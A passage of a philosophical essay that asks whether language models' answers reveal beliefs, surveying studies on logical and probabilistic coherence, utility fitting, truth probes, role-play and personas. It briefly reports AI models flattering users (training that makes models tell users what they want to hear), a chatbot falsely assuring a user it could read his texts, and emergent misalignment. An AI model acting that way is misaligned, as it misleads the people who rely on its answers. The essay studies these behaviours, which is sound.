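In the window example, suppose two contexts are "It is not raining, and there are drops on the window" and "It is not raining, and the window is dry". Their evidence sets, {v} and {u}, exactly cover {v, u}, the evidence set of the shorter context "It is not raining". Exact covering requires a model that answers yes to a question in both longer contexts to answer yes in the short one too. The question "Does the text mention a window?" breaks this rule, much as "I know whether there are drops on the window" did, so the experimenter must exclude questions about the text itself.

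No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language model's answers satisfy Marti's conditions. Researchers have tested related requirements one at a time, mostly negation, implication and the laws of probability. The closest proposal, *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), suggests evaluating language models with representation theorems from decision theory. If a theorem's conditions are necessary and sufficient for meeting a standard, a model whose answers satisfy them all will pass any other test of that standard on the same answers. The evaluator also doesn't need to know which answers are correct.

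### Where to set the threshold

Suppose an answer counts as acceptance if its probability is at least 0.9. A model gives 0.92 to p, "The train will be on time", and 0.92 to q, "It will be dry in Lisbon tomorrow". If the two are independent, the four possible combinations have these probabilities:

| World | p | q | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | 0.8464 |
| 2 | true | false | 0.0736 |
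| 3 | false | true | 0.0736 |
| 4 | false | false | 0.0064 |

The model accepts p and accepts q, but not p ∧ q, which has a probability of only about 0.85. No belief set fits these answers. Accepting p requires a belief set without worlds 3 and 4, and accepting q requires one without worlds 2 and 4, so p ∧ q would be true in every remaining world. The probabilities in the table are still coherent, so a model can fail closure under logical consequence because of uncertainty rather than a logical error.

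Changing the threshold changes which sentences the model accepts individually but not in conjunction, but some such sentences remain. With a threshold of 0.8, the model accepts this conjunction, but if two independent sentences each have probability 0.85, it accepts both and not their conjunction, which has probability of about 0.72. With a threshold of 0.99, the same happens for two independent sentences with probability 0.992 each, because their conjunction has probability of about 0.984.

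An experimenter can avoid the threshold by testing the probabilities directly. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of stated probabilities fits some probability function if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book, a combination of bets at those prices that guarantees a profit. Suppose the model had given p ∧ q only 0.80. A bettor could then buy a ticket from the model for €0.80 that pays €1 if both sentences are true, and sell the model similar tickets on p and on q for €0.92 each. The bettor starts €1.04 ahead and loses at most €1 of that, which guarantees a profit of at least €0.04. So 0.80 is incoherent, but 0.85 is coherent.

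Some of Marti's conditions still hold when accepting a sentence means giving it a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9. A coherent model that accepts a sentence must also accept everything that sentence implies, as must the cautious speaker who accepts whatever seems more likely than not. Exact covering also holds if the covering evidence sets don't overlap. The probability of a sentence given "It is not raining" is then a weighted average of its probabilities in the two longer contexts, so if both are above 0.9, the average is too. Exact covering can fail if the sets overlap. Suppose world v is ten times as likely as each of the worlds w and u. A sentence true only at v then has a probability of about 0.91 given {w, v} and given {v, u}, but only 0.83 given all three worlds.

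### Other choices the experimenter has to make

The probability of a "yes" might be the probability the model assigns to "yes" as the first word of its answer, the share of yeses when the experimenter repeats the question, or the number the model gives when asked how likely the sentence is. These quantities can differ, since a model that puts the chance of rain at 0.6 might still answer yes to "Will it rain?" almost every time because yes is the better guess. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the first and third measures on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, using sentences and their negations, whose probabilities should add up to 1. The deviation from 1 was 0.293 for first-word probabilities and 0.122 for stated ones.

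"Is it not probable that…?" can sound like an invitation to say yes, so *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) begins its main questions with "Is it true that" or "Is it false that". The experimenter must also decide whether two wordings count as the same sentence. If they don't, an interpreter can assign them different meanings, and conflicting answers violate none of the conditions. Andrews would count such conflicts as violations. Counting them makes the test stricter, but it assumes that the model's sentences have their English meanings, which a radical interpreter would have to find out. Andrews also advises giving the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because answers given in different roles need not agree.

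A model's answers can be much more consistent when the questions come in one conversation rather than several. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film reaching a certain review score, and looked for Dutch books in 30 scenarios. When each question had its own chat, the models broke the probability rules in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a lasting representation, shared across chats, that would keep their answers consistent.

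Separate chats test Marti's conditions better than a single conversation does. In a conversation, each answer becomes part of the context for the next question, so strictly speaking each question is asked in a new situation. The model may also adjust its later answers to fit the earlier ones. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that answers to separate prompts should all fit one probability function.

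Using the claims in the context as the model's evidence also assumes that the model treats them as true, which it might not. If the context includes the claim that Paris is in Italy, a sensible model may answer as though the writer had made a mistake. We could instead define the evidence as the exact text the model has received, but then the covering conditions would rule out very little, as they did for the speaker who remembered different radio forecasts.

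### Negation, implication and rewording

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 questions and four variants of each. One question states that the ground is wet if it is raining, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. A variant replaces the first statement with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." Others add a double negation, ask the opposite question or change only the grammar. They ran the tests in April 2026:

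| Model | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning got 98.7% of the passive rewordings right but only 72.4% of the contrapositives, so its main difficulty was logic, not unfamiliar phrasing. A threshold can't justify these errors as it did the conjunction failures, because the conclusion follows with certainty if the model takes the context as given.

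GPT-5.4's score stayed the same with more reasoning, but its results on two kinds of question changed a lot. It got all five versions right for 94% of the questions with nested negations, up from 50%. For questions about "all" and "some", its score fell from 92% to 20%, because it answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250 and was wrong each time. In Marti's terms, it failed to accept consequences of the context, which is a different fault from accepting both a sentence and its negation.

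Language models also often fail to change their answers when an open question is negated. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" Across eight models, the answer stayed the same in 37–71% of cases. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The open-source models were more likely to repeat an answer when they were more confident in it.

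Marti suspects that when a human speaker systematically violates the conditions, the interpreter has misidentified the logical words. That explanation doesn't seem to hold in general for these models. Every model Gu and Chen tested with yes-or-no questions correctly answered both a question and its negated version at least 92% of the time. The two experiments used different models, but together they suggest that an interpreter could identify "not" from yes-or-no answers and still mispredict the answers to "What is not…?"

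### Probabilities and forecasts

Work on forecasting set the pattern for tests of probabilistic coherence. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, put logically related questions about future events to models in separate queries. They measured each inconsistency by the profit it would guarantee a trader who bet against the forecasts. A set of forecasts failed if it was at least as exploitable as giving 0.5 to a sentence and 0.6 to its negation. These were the failure rates for o1-mini, then one of the better reasoning models, on questions from prediction markets:

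| Relation between the questions | Requirement | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| negation | the probabilities add up to 1 | 58% |
| paraphrase | the probabilities are equal | 56% |
| implication | the consequence is at least as probable | 27% |
| conjunction | the conjunction lies within the permitted range | 24% |

The last two rules allow a range of answers, which partly explains why o1-mini broke them less often. The results also depend heavily on how much inconsistency a test tolerates. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) requires estimates of conditional probabilities to satisfy four inequalities almost exactly, and no model did so in more than 0.206% of cases in any subject area.

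Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, those with more consistent conditional probabilities tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of up to 0.92. But when they adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of inconsistency, its accuracy and its performance on other consistency checks did not reliably improve. They note that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything would pass the checks for negation and paraphrase.

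Newer models do much better, at least when the context contains the information they need. *Latent Coherence* (Potash 2026) tested seven of them on the law of total probability, the rule that preserves exact covering under a threshold. In one type of question, the context gives a news source's record of true and false reports, and the model has to judge from it whether the source is careful. Suppose a model gives "The source is careful" a probability of 0.6, and gives the source's latest claim 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The claim should then have a probability of 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.74. If the model answers 0.80 when asked about the claim directly, the gap is 0.34 in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p).

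Potash asked each question in a separate call and worded some of them three different ways. A gap that changes direction with the wording is noise, which averaging could reduce, but a gap that persists across wordings means the judgments themselves conflict.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Clearly above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | no |
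| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | yes |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | no |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | yes |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | no |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | yes |

The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it gives more weight to a few large conflicts. The average gaps for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than two percentage points. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same average gap, but GLM's comes mostly from how the questions are worded, while Gemini's judgments conflict whatever the wording. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors.

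The hardest questions concerned conjunctions of several claims. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give these conjunctions more probability than their parts justified, and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to give them less. An interpreter who corrected every model's answers in the same direction would therefore make some of them worse.

These results look better than those of Filbry and colleagues for separate chats, but the two experiments differ in their tasks as well as in the age of their models. Potash's contexts contain all the relevant records, so a capable model can work out the same answer each time. Forecasts draw on what the model learned in training, and separate chats may draw on different parts of it. If that explains the difference in results, even the newest models may be less coherent about the world in general than about a short text.

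### When the evidence changes

A speaker with a plausibility order can give up a belief after learning more, but must accept the same sentences whenever the evidence is the same. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, come close to testing this by withdrawing evidence. In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate with priority or, if none has it, the one with the highest score. The scores are 7 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C, and B has priority. The model chooses B, and the experimenter then withdraws the statement that B has priority. B is still the right choice because it has the highest score.

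Ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters always chose correctly at first. After a reason was withdrawn, they were right in only 46.7% of the cases where the answer should stay the same, compared with 93.1% of those where it should change. Many models apparently treated withdrawing a reason as withdrawing the conclusion. A short written explanation before the answer raised the lower figure to 74.5%. These models are small by current standards, so the results may not be a good guide to how the best ones perform.

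Whether such a model violates exact covering depends on what counts as its evidence. If only statements that haven't been withdrawn count, then withdrawing B's priority leaves the same evidence as never mentioning it, and the model should choose B in both cases. If the whole text counts, including the withdrawn statement and the model's first answer, the evidence differs between the two cases and the condition doesn't apply. The first reading makes more sense here because the task explicitly requires the model to disregard the withdrawn statement. A direct test would compare the model's choice after the withdrawal with its choice in a new chat that contains only the rule and the scores.

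Filbry and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which evidence accumulates. In a game of Twenty Questions, they compared each model's probabilities for the possible animals with those Bayes' rule gives from the model's own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal. In another task, the model had to identify an invented protein from up to six experiments, with every relevant probability supplied. Without reasoning, all five models departed widely from Bayes' rule, and their final success rates were at least 30% lower than those of an ideal reasoner. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner on the easier version of the protein task and stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions about animals.

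The animal game is closer to what a theory of interpretation needs, because it tests whether a model's own judgments fit together. In the protein task, the experimenter provides all the numbers, so the task mainly tests whether the model can calculate.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

The best-known attempt to represent a language model's attitudes using decision theory concerns preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred and looked for a utility function that fitted the choices. In the fitted model, the probability of choosing the outcome with higher utility rises with the difference between the two utilities. They found that more capable language models had more coherent preferences, and concluded that value systems emerge in these models in a meaningful sense.

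Any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many outcomes can be represented by a utility function, so a good fit to the ranking shows little more than that the choices contain no cycles. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote six variants of each, three less desirable and three more desirable. They compared all seven versions with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A model that prefers A to B should prefer an improved version of A to B at least as often.

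When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But against the unrelated outcomes, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences never went down. Size did not help consistently:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

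The measure is strict, because one changed answer among 140 can make a sequence fail. A rising curve fitted most sequences well, so the models have preferences that roughly follow the intended order. The evidence against the claim that coherence grows with scale is stronger, because the same strict measure applies to all three sizes of GPT-5.4.

Other critics question whether the utilities matter outside the experiment. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the same models for essays, translations and other texts, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Judges preferred the text written for the high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt urged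 the model to make an effort, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better work. The fitted utilities accurately describe the models' choices between outcomes, but it would be a mistake to read them as motives.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) raises a similar problem for amounts of money. If a model assigns monetary values to two offers separately, the difference between those values should match its stated compensation for exchanging one offer for the other. The paper concludes that models' judgments are not consistent in this way.

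Savage derived beliefs and utilities together from choices, but none of these experiments does. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for both its probabilities and its decision, then look for the costs that best explain the decision. This resembles Marti's basic account, which also takes the beliefs as given.

A 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito would allow a stricter test. The model divides a budget between tickets that pay €1 if it rains and tickets that pay €1 if it is dry, at various prices. Suppose it buys more rain tickets than dry ones when rain tickets cost twice as much. If it maximises expected utility and each extra euro is worth no more than the last, its probability for rain must be at least twice its probability for dry weather. If it then buys more dry tickets when both cost the same, its probability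 for dry weather must be at least as high as for rain, so no single probability function fits both purchases. The theorem gives a condition that rules out all such conflicts. If a finite set of purchases meets that condition, there is a probability function and a utility function that fit them all. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no one who had applied such a test to a language model.

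## Whether a language model's answers show what it believes

Suppose a language model passed all these tests, and its answers fitted a belief set and a meaning function perfectly. This would show only that the model answers as if it had those beliefs, just as Savage's theorem shows only that agents choose as if they had certain credences. Some philosophers think this is enough for belief, provided the fit is of the right kind. Others also require a suitable state inside the network, and some deny that language models believe anything.

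### Belief as what predicts behaviour

Interpretationists take the first view. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply it to language models in their 2025 manuscript *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide*. By their definition, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them (quoted in Smolin and Wilder 2026, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*). Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, add that on this view the beliefs and desires should be coherent and fairly simple. Goldstein and Lederman think that ChatGPT meets this standard within a conversation, and that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless and also has whatever goals the prompt gives it.

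A representation theorem allows a contrived model as long as it fits exactly. Interpretationists tolerate some errors, but their hypothesis also has to fit answers the interpreter has not yet seen.

Smolin and Wilder tested nine language models in this way. They used 500 cases from each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher result. For each case they asked 16 questions. Some asked how probable the event was, and others asked for a decision. For example, these three instructions should all lead to the same decision:

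- Act if the probability is above 20%.
- Act or don't act, given that missing a real case costs four times as much as a false alarm.
- Take or refuse a bet that wins 4 points if the event occurs and loses 1 point if it does not.

With a credence of p, acting is worthwhile whenever 4p > 1 − p, which means p > 0.2.

For each case, Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number z between 0 and 1 from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. A number with unlimited decimal places could encode any pattern of answers, so they restricted how a decision could depend on it:

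log-odds of acting = α + β · (log-odds of z), with β > 0.

A higher z can therefore only make the model more likely to act, and α and β are the same for every case. For the most capable models, ordering pairs of answers by z was correct about 80–95% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The predictions stayed accurate for areas and types of instruction that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit the formula. Weaker models were less predictable, and many needed more confidence to take a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction.

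In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers combined. This supports asking a model as a way to find out what it thinks. But the experiment does not show what z measures. A model with no view of its own could produce the same answers by estimating what a competent doctor would say about each patient. Interpretationists would reply that a model which consistently acts on such an estimate has made it its own view. Smolin and Wilder don't take sides, and they acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

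### Belief as a state inside the network

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model. One can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive money, and money may not motivate it. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models' behaviour was too limited, since models only produced text and did no long-term planning. That reason is much weaker now that models carry out long tasks as agents.

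On the other hand, researchers can record everything that happens inside a network. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, something by which the network marks a sentence as true or false and which it then uses to decide what to write. They set four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Requirement | What the representation must do |
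|---|---|
| accuracy | mark true sentences as true, on subjects the model should know about |
| coherence | treat rewordings alike and respect "not", "and" and "or" |
| uniformity | work in the same way for cities, numbers and other subjects |
| use | guide what the model writes, as a belief would |

They compare accuracy to Davidson's principle of charity. To illustrate use, they imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it should start recommending the newspaper.

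Researchers usually search with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity. They feed the network many true and false sentences and record its activity at one layer for each one as a vector (a long list of numbers). They then train the probe to find a direction along which true sentences score higher than false ones.

An early probe of this kind was right more than 80% of the time about common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, no better than guessing. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a later finding that would explain this. Language models seem to have two relevant directions, one that separates true sentences from false ones in general and one that reverses when the sentence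 contains a negation. With made-up scores:

| Sentence | General direction | Reversing direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Paris is in Spain. | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain. | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Both directions work equally well on the first two sentences. A probe trained on such sentences might add the two scores together, and it could then do no better than chance on the last two sentences.

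Including negations in the training data helps with this problem, but others are harder to remove. Researchers can train a probe only on sentences whose truth they are sure of, and most of these are also sentences that experts accept and that anyone can check online, so a probe that detected expert opinion instead of truth would pass the same tests. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models have internal representations according to several leading theories of representation. But Friedman and Duede report that Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence unclear on whether models use a representation of truth to guide what they write.

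### Reasons to deny belief

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan argues that when we ask a language model a question, we are asking which words are likely to follow the ones we gave it. On this view, if the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", we have learned something about the statistics of human writing.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system achieves it. Natural selection favored those of our ancestors who left descendants, and this helped produce creatures that form true beliefs. A network might likewise represent what is true because this helps it predict text. The reply seems right to me, but it only removes an objection. Whether a particular network represents what is true for this reason is an empirical question.

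David Chalmers defines a *quasi-belief* as what interpretationists call a belief, without claiming that it is a real one, so that research can go on before that question is settled. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes him as observing that most philosophers don't think the right kind of behaviour is enough for belief. His *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly proposes a broad notion of attitudes that does not require a mind, so that even a thermostat has a goal. Quasi-beliefs are convenient for predicting what models do, but having one doesn't guarantee an internal state, so someone who wants to know whether a model is lying may need more.

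### Sincere answers, flattery and role-play

The acceptance principle connects beliefs only with sincere answers. One reason to doubt that chat models answer sincerely is that developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. Herrmann and Levinstein note that this training makes models better at telling users what they want to hear.

Suppose a user asks whether their business plan is sound, and the model says yes. It might believe that the plan is sound and want to be accurate, or believe that the plan is bad and want to please. To find out, the user could present the plan as a rival's:

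| Belief about the plan | Aim | Answer about "my plan" | Answer about "my rival's plan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound | accuracy | yes | yes |
| bad | to please | yes | no |

An interpretationist treats honesty as one of the desires to be inferred, so the interpreter doesn't have to assume it. But this brings back Davidson's later problem, in which the interpreter must infer desires as well as beliefs and meanings.

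Role-play is harder to deal with. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account on which a network first learns from human writing to produce many characters, or personas, and further training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. If this is right, a model's ordinary answers are also in character, so we can't identify the sincere ones simply by excluding role-play.

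*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses probes to investigate this in models playing historical figures such as Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, who would have accepted claims we now know to be false. It compares these models with others that had undergone *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated ways.

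The researchers then measured how far each kind of training had turned the truth direction inside the network. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, and a cosine of 0 means that they are at right angles:

| Comparison | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| truth direction before and after training to play a character | about 0.97 | about 14° |
| truth direction before and after emergent misalignment | about 0.58 | about 55° |
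| truth direction and the direction for what people of the period believed | −0.003 | about 90° |

The model playing Thucydides may therefore say false things while still distinguishing truth from falsehood much as before. The last row is a check that the truth probe was not simply detecting what the character would say. Emergent misalignment had the larger effect even when both kinds of training had the same budget. (A cosine of 0.58 is still a strong resemblance, because in a space with thousands of dimensions unrelated directions are nearly always close to right angles.)

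However, the angle only indicates whether the network represents truth in the same way, and individual sentences could still move between the true and false sides. Playing a character had some effect of this kind on falsehoods that people of the period believed, but no matching effect on truths they rejected. A different method of character training, used on a larger model, did lower the scores of modern truths. So roles vary in how deeply they affect a model, and an interpreter can't assume that what a model says in character leaves its other beliefs unchanged.

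### Whose beliefs they are

An interpreter has to decide which answers come from the same speaker. With Kurt this was obvious, but one network can hold thousands of conversations at once and play many characters. Beckmann and Butlin discuss these candidates, among others:

| Candidate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| the network itself | it behaves very differently in different contexts |
| the hardware running it | several machines may share one conversation, and one machine may run many |
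| the network as it runs in one conversation | another network may take over partway through |
| the whole conversation, whichever networks produce it | its parts may have little in common internally |
| one character during one conversation | a new character starts with the old one's memories |
| one character across all conversations | it may believe something in one conversation and deny it in another |

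Chalmers prefers the whole conversation. Beckmann and Butlin consider the network in one conversation and the two kinds of character the strongest candidates. Jonathan Birch rejects all of these. Keeling and Street (2026) explain that he considers characters projections in the user's mind, partly because several networks may produce a single conversation. He also thinks each step of the computation is too weakly connected to the next for anything with a mind to persist.

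Beckmann and Butlin answer that a network stores the results of its earlier computations and draws on them for each new word. They tested this with Qwen 3 32B and a conversation in which the model had drifted into a character that claimed to be conscious. They left the text unchanged but moved the stored results for the model's own turns about 15% towards the ordinary Assistant, then asked "Who are you?" ten times. Every time, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the altered one called itself a language model.

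The experiment is preliminary, but it indicates how a character lasts from one turn to the next. It is less effective against Birch, because the same network could normally recompute all the stored results from the transcript, so they add no information to what the transcript and the network supply together.

In Marti's theory, the interpreter must explain all of a speaker's answers with one meaning function and one plausibility order, so it matters which answers we assign to the same speaker. If we combine the ordinary Assistant's answers with those it gives as Thucydides, no single order is likely to fit them all. If we treat each conversation as having a separate speaker, we have much less evidence about each one. An interpreter who may divide the record anywhere can also explain away every conflict by assigning the conflicting answers to different speakers. To prevent this, Goldstein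 and Lederman require the interpreter not to divide the system too finely.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's answers depend on the reasoning that precedes them. They took 30 cases from each area and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five pieces of reasoning about each case. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers given after one piece still helped predict decisions made after another, though usually less well than answers given after the same piece as the decision.

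It therefore makes sense to combine conversations when studying a model's general knowledge, and to separate them when studying its judgment of a particular case. But the model may not hold a single set of beliefs even within one conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a network can represent a claim as factual at the start and as non-factual at the end. This happened with claims related to the conversation, while the representation of general information mostly stayed the same.

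### Whether the community fixes the meanings

If a model's sentences have their ordinary English meanings, the interpreter only needs to find the beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that even new text from a language model can inherit its meaning from the human writing it learned from. On this view the model resembles a library, whose books have meaning although the library has no beliefs. Names that a model invents for new things are a difficulty for this view. If a model calls part of a program it writes "Bramble", no human has ever used the word for that thing. We could explain the name by saying that the model intended it to refer to that part, but having such intentions would make the model more like a librarian.

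*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that literal meaning requires certain intentions, that language models cannot plausibly have them, and that models cannot make up for this by deferring to human speakers. Others think a model's words can have meaning without such intentions in the model. According to *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Steffen Koch traces the names a model uses back through its training data to the people who wrote them. The article rejects this explanation and appeals instead to the intentions of the model's designers.

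I find it hard to believe that a language model's answers are meaningless, since people check them and find them true or false every day. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT assuring a user named Guinzburg that it could read and assess Guinzburg's texts, when it was not retrieving them. We can criticise these assurances only because their plain meaning sets a standard that the chatbot could not meet.

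But an interpreter can know what ChatGPT's false assurances meant without knowing whether ChatGPT believed them, was trying to please, or had no view about its own abilities. An interpreter who simply applied the acceptance principle would conclude that it believed them.

### From Davidson's data towards Lewis's

Chalmers adds a computational version of radical interpretation to Davidson's behavioural version and Lewis's physical one. The interpreter starts from a network's structure, weights, activity, inputs, outputs and history, and from relevant facts about its surroundings. A language model's developers have access to nearly all of these facts, unlike Lewis's data about Karl. Chalmers hopes that researchers will eventually build a "thought logger", which would list a system's attitudes as they change. During a chess game, it might record the goal of winning and a credence of 0.8 that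 a certain queen move will win.

Data of this kind can help distinguish models that give the same answers. The flatterer and the honest model both say yes to "Is my plan sound?", but a good probe might show that only one of them represents the plan as sound. Probes solve a smaller problem than Lewis's, however, because researchers train them on English sentences already sorted into true and false. The researchers therefore assume what the sentences mean, and a form of charity, before they identify any beliefs.

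The interpreter also needs principles that connect activity with belief, as Lewis did. Chalmers describes two that appear in many theories:

- *Information:* a state represents what it normally correlates with.
- *Use:* a state represents what the system uses it to deal with.

Two kinds of evidence support the best-known result, which comes from a network that learned to play the board game Othello. A probe could detect from the network's activity whether a given square held a black tile. When researchers altered this activity to indicate a white tile, the network made moves that suited a board with a white tile there.

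The evidence is less clear for beliefs about the wider world. In another experiment Chalmers discusses, researchers edited a network so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as a believer would. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "Rome has a tower called the Eiffel Tower" describe the same fact, so a subject with a single belief set should accept both or neither.

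Friedman and Duede identify another gap, which is that someone can act on an assumption without believing it, as when a lawyer assumes that a client is innocent. (The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this attitude "acceptance", in a different sense from Marti's.) Such an assumption can be accurate, fit with the person's other assumptions and guide what they do, so it could meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements. Unlike a belief, though, it depends on what is at stake as well as on the evidence.

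Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers must observe models in many circumstances, and that examining their internals is not enough. Researchers could combine the two methods by giving a model the same medical record several times, changing only how serious a wrong diagnosis would be, and noting both its answers and the probe's score for "The patient has kidney disease". If the score changed with the seriousness of an error, the probe would probably be tracking a working assumption. If only the model's decision changed, that would be better evidence of a belief. Lewis's mature theory, on which beliefs are inner states with typical roles, also requires both kinds of evidence.
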